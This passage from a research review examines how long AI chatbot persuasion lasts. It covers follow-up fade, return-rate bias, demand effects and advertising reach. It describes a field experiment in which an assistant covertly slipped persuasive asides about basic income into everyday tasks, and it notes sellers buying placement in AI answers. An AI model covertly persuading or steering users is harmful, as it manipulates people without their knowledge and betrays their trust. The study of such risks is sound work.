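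Changes in opinions on policies seem to fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first *Levers* experiment after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recontacted people five weeks after they had either talked about immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. The longest follow-up was in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three 2026 experiments.

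| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *Levers* | 8.8 points | 3.2 points, one month | 36% |
| Claude, Chen and colleagues | 0.36 of a step | 0.21 of a step, five weeks | 57% |
| Video, Chen and colleagues | 0.35 of a step | 0.20 of a step, five weeks | 56% |
| AI, 2026 experiments | 12.9 points | 1.9 points, 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, 2026 experiments | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, 5–10 months | 5% |

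The steps are on a five-point scale. In the *Levers* experiment, 42% of the effect of a second conversation remained after a month. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

How much of the initial effect remains after a month depends partly on the question. The 57% for Claude is an average across three questions about immigrants' access to college funding and benefits. One of these was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees. On that question, Claude and the video each raised the share of people in favour by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 a month later, so only 38% of the initial effect remained.

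The decline also seems to slow over time. If 40% of the effect survived each month, AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to 0.1 after five months. The measured effect was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Some of the difference may come from the studies using different models and issues, but predicting the effect after a year from the effect after a month would be unwise.

At the last follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4), whose effect was no longer detectable. AI may have kept from 3% to 26% of its effect, and the human persuaders from none to 26%, so this doesn't establish that AI's effects fade more slowly.

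The donation experiment also had a follow-up about four and a half months later, in which the researchers gave persuadees a new £1 bonus and again let them donate some of it. Neither the earlier conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on these donations, so there is no evidence that either persuader created regular donors.

### Who returns for the follow-up

Follow-up surveys always lose some participants. Chen and colleagues heard back from 3,412 of 5,198 participants, and 2,782 of the 4,055 persuadees in the 2026 policy experiments answered the follow-up. If the people who don't respond differ between groups, their absence can distort the result, just as dropout during the experiment can.

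Suppose a conversation has no lasting effect at all. In both the AI group and the control group, half the people rate a policy at 70 and half at 30, for an average of 50. In the control group, 70% of each half returns. In the AI group, 70% of the supporters return but only 60% of the opponents, perhaps because some of them resented the conversation. The average among those who return is then

control group: (0.7 × 70 + 0.7 × 30) / 1.4 = 50

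AI group: (0.7 × 70 + 0.6 × 30) / 1.3 = 51.5

The researchers would report a lasting effect of 1.5 points when there was none, and that false effect would be nearly as large as the 1.9 points in the real follow-up. The difference between the return rates, 65% and 70%, would be a warning sign. Equal return rates would make this error less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because one group could lose more opponents and the other more supporters.

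In the 2026 follow-up, return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and AI's lead held when the researchers weighted the results for differences in who returned and calculated bounds for the missing people. Persuadees had held about four conversations each, and the follow-up asked about every policy they had discussed, so someone who had talked to both an AI and a person returned with both results or neither. The 1.5-point lead over human persuaders is therefore probably less vulnerable to selective return than the 1.9-point effect measured against the control group.

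A second mistake is to compare the immediate effect on everyone with the later effect on those who returned. If those people were easier to persuade, the effect would seem more durable than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the immediate effects for only the conversations they followed up. The table shows the recalculated figures.

### Eagerness to please the researchers

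As with written messages, a neutral control group doesn't rule out demand effects, in which persuadees change their answers to please the researchers. Ten months later, though, few people will remember which way a stranger argued on each of four policies, so politeness is unlikely to explain the 1.9 points that remained. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument for their results. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that faded or polite answers that people had no reason to repeat, and the follow-up can't distinguish them. The 1.9 points are therefore a rough minimum for the real change. Demand effects are less of a concern for AI's immediate lead over human persuaders, since persuadees had about as much reason to be polite in either case.

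When the stakes are real, participants have to give something up to please the researchers, such as money for a donation or an email address for a petition. These losses are small, though, and some people might give up 20 pence to look generous. The book experiment is better protected against this problem because participants in four of the five groups didn't know which books were sponsored, so they couldn't choose them to please anyone. In the fifth group, the sponsored books were labeled, and people chose them slightly less often than without labels, which is the opposite of what eagerness to please would produce.

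Researchers could also measure the problem directly. Before the final rating, they could tell a random half of the persuadees that the research team expects the AI to change minds, and tell the other half that the team expects it to fail. If the first group's ratings moved 3 points further, the team's stated expectations alone could shift the results by that much.

### Who would choose to have the conversation

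Paid participants have to talk to the AI to complete the study, but people outside the study can ignore it. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Chen and colleagues measured this difficulty by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a political chatbot. An advertisement offering $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

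The researchers used these campaigns and the cost of recruiting people through a survey company to estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. That comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The researchers asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot's.

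A company that runs a popular chatbot could persuade people without advertisements by building persuasion into conversations they were already having. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment on universal basic income described earlier, tested this by paying 3,160 American voters to use an assistant for everyday tasks. After five weeks, only a third of the group assigned to hidden persuasion had seen an argument about basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end 40% of that group still hadn't seen one.

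The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Among people who encountered the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, so limited exposure halved the average effect. The remaining fivefold difference from the open conversation came from weaker persuasion. The hidden arguments were brief asides, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more of these asides but were no more persuaded.

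Users noticed even the assistant's asides, though it could have argued harder. Compared with the control group, they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Few people bring up elections with a chatbot unprompted. The same study cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%.

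These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation is higher. If every user had ten conversations a week and each had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, about a third of users would have at least one about elections in eight weeks. The real figure is probably lower, because people who follow politics have a disproportionate share of these conversations. They also tend to have the firmest opinions.

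### A weak message to many or a strong conversation with a few

The earlier comparison of an email with a chat used invented response rates, but the $1 advertisement gives a real rate for the chat. Suppose a campaign can show the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement either an invitation to chat or a short written argument. The example takes the effects of the chat and the argument from GPT-4o's conversations and 200-word messages in the *Levers* experiment, and assumes that 5% of people would read the argument.

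| | Conversation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| People who take part | 73 (0.9%) | 413 (5%) |
| Effect on each, straight afterwards | 8.8 points | 6.05 points |
| Average across all 8,253 | 0.08 points | 0.30 points |
| Effect on each, a month later | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Average across all 8,253 | 0.03 points | 0.15 points |

The message persuades each person less than the conversation does, but its total effect is about four times as large at first and five times as large after a month. It would match the conversation's total immediate effect if only 106 people (1.3% of the audience) read it. The example again assumes that people who read and people who chat are equally easy to persuade. It also assumes that the chatbot has the effect of a nine-minute conversation, although many of the people who answered the advertisement may have left much sooner.

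Shopping is different because people already ask AI for advice, so a seller who pays for a place in the answers doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.
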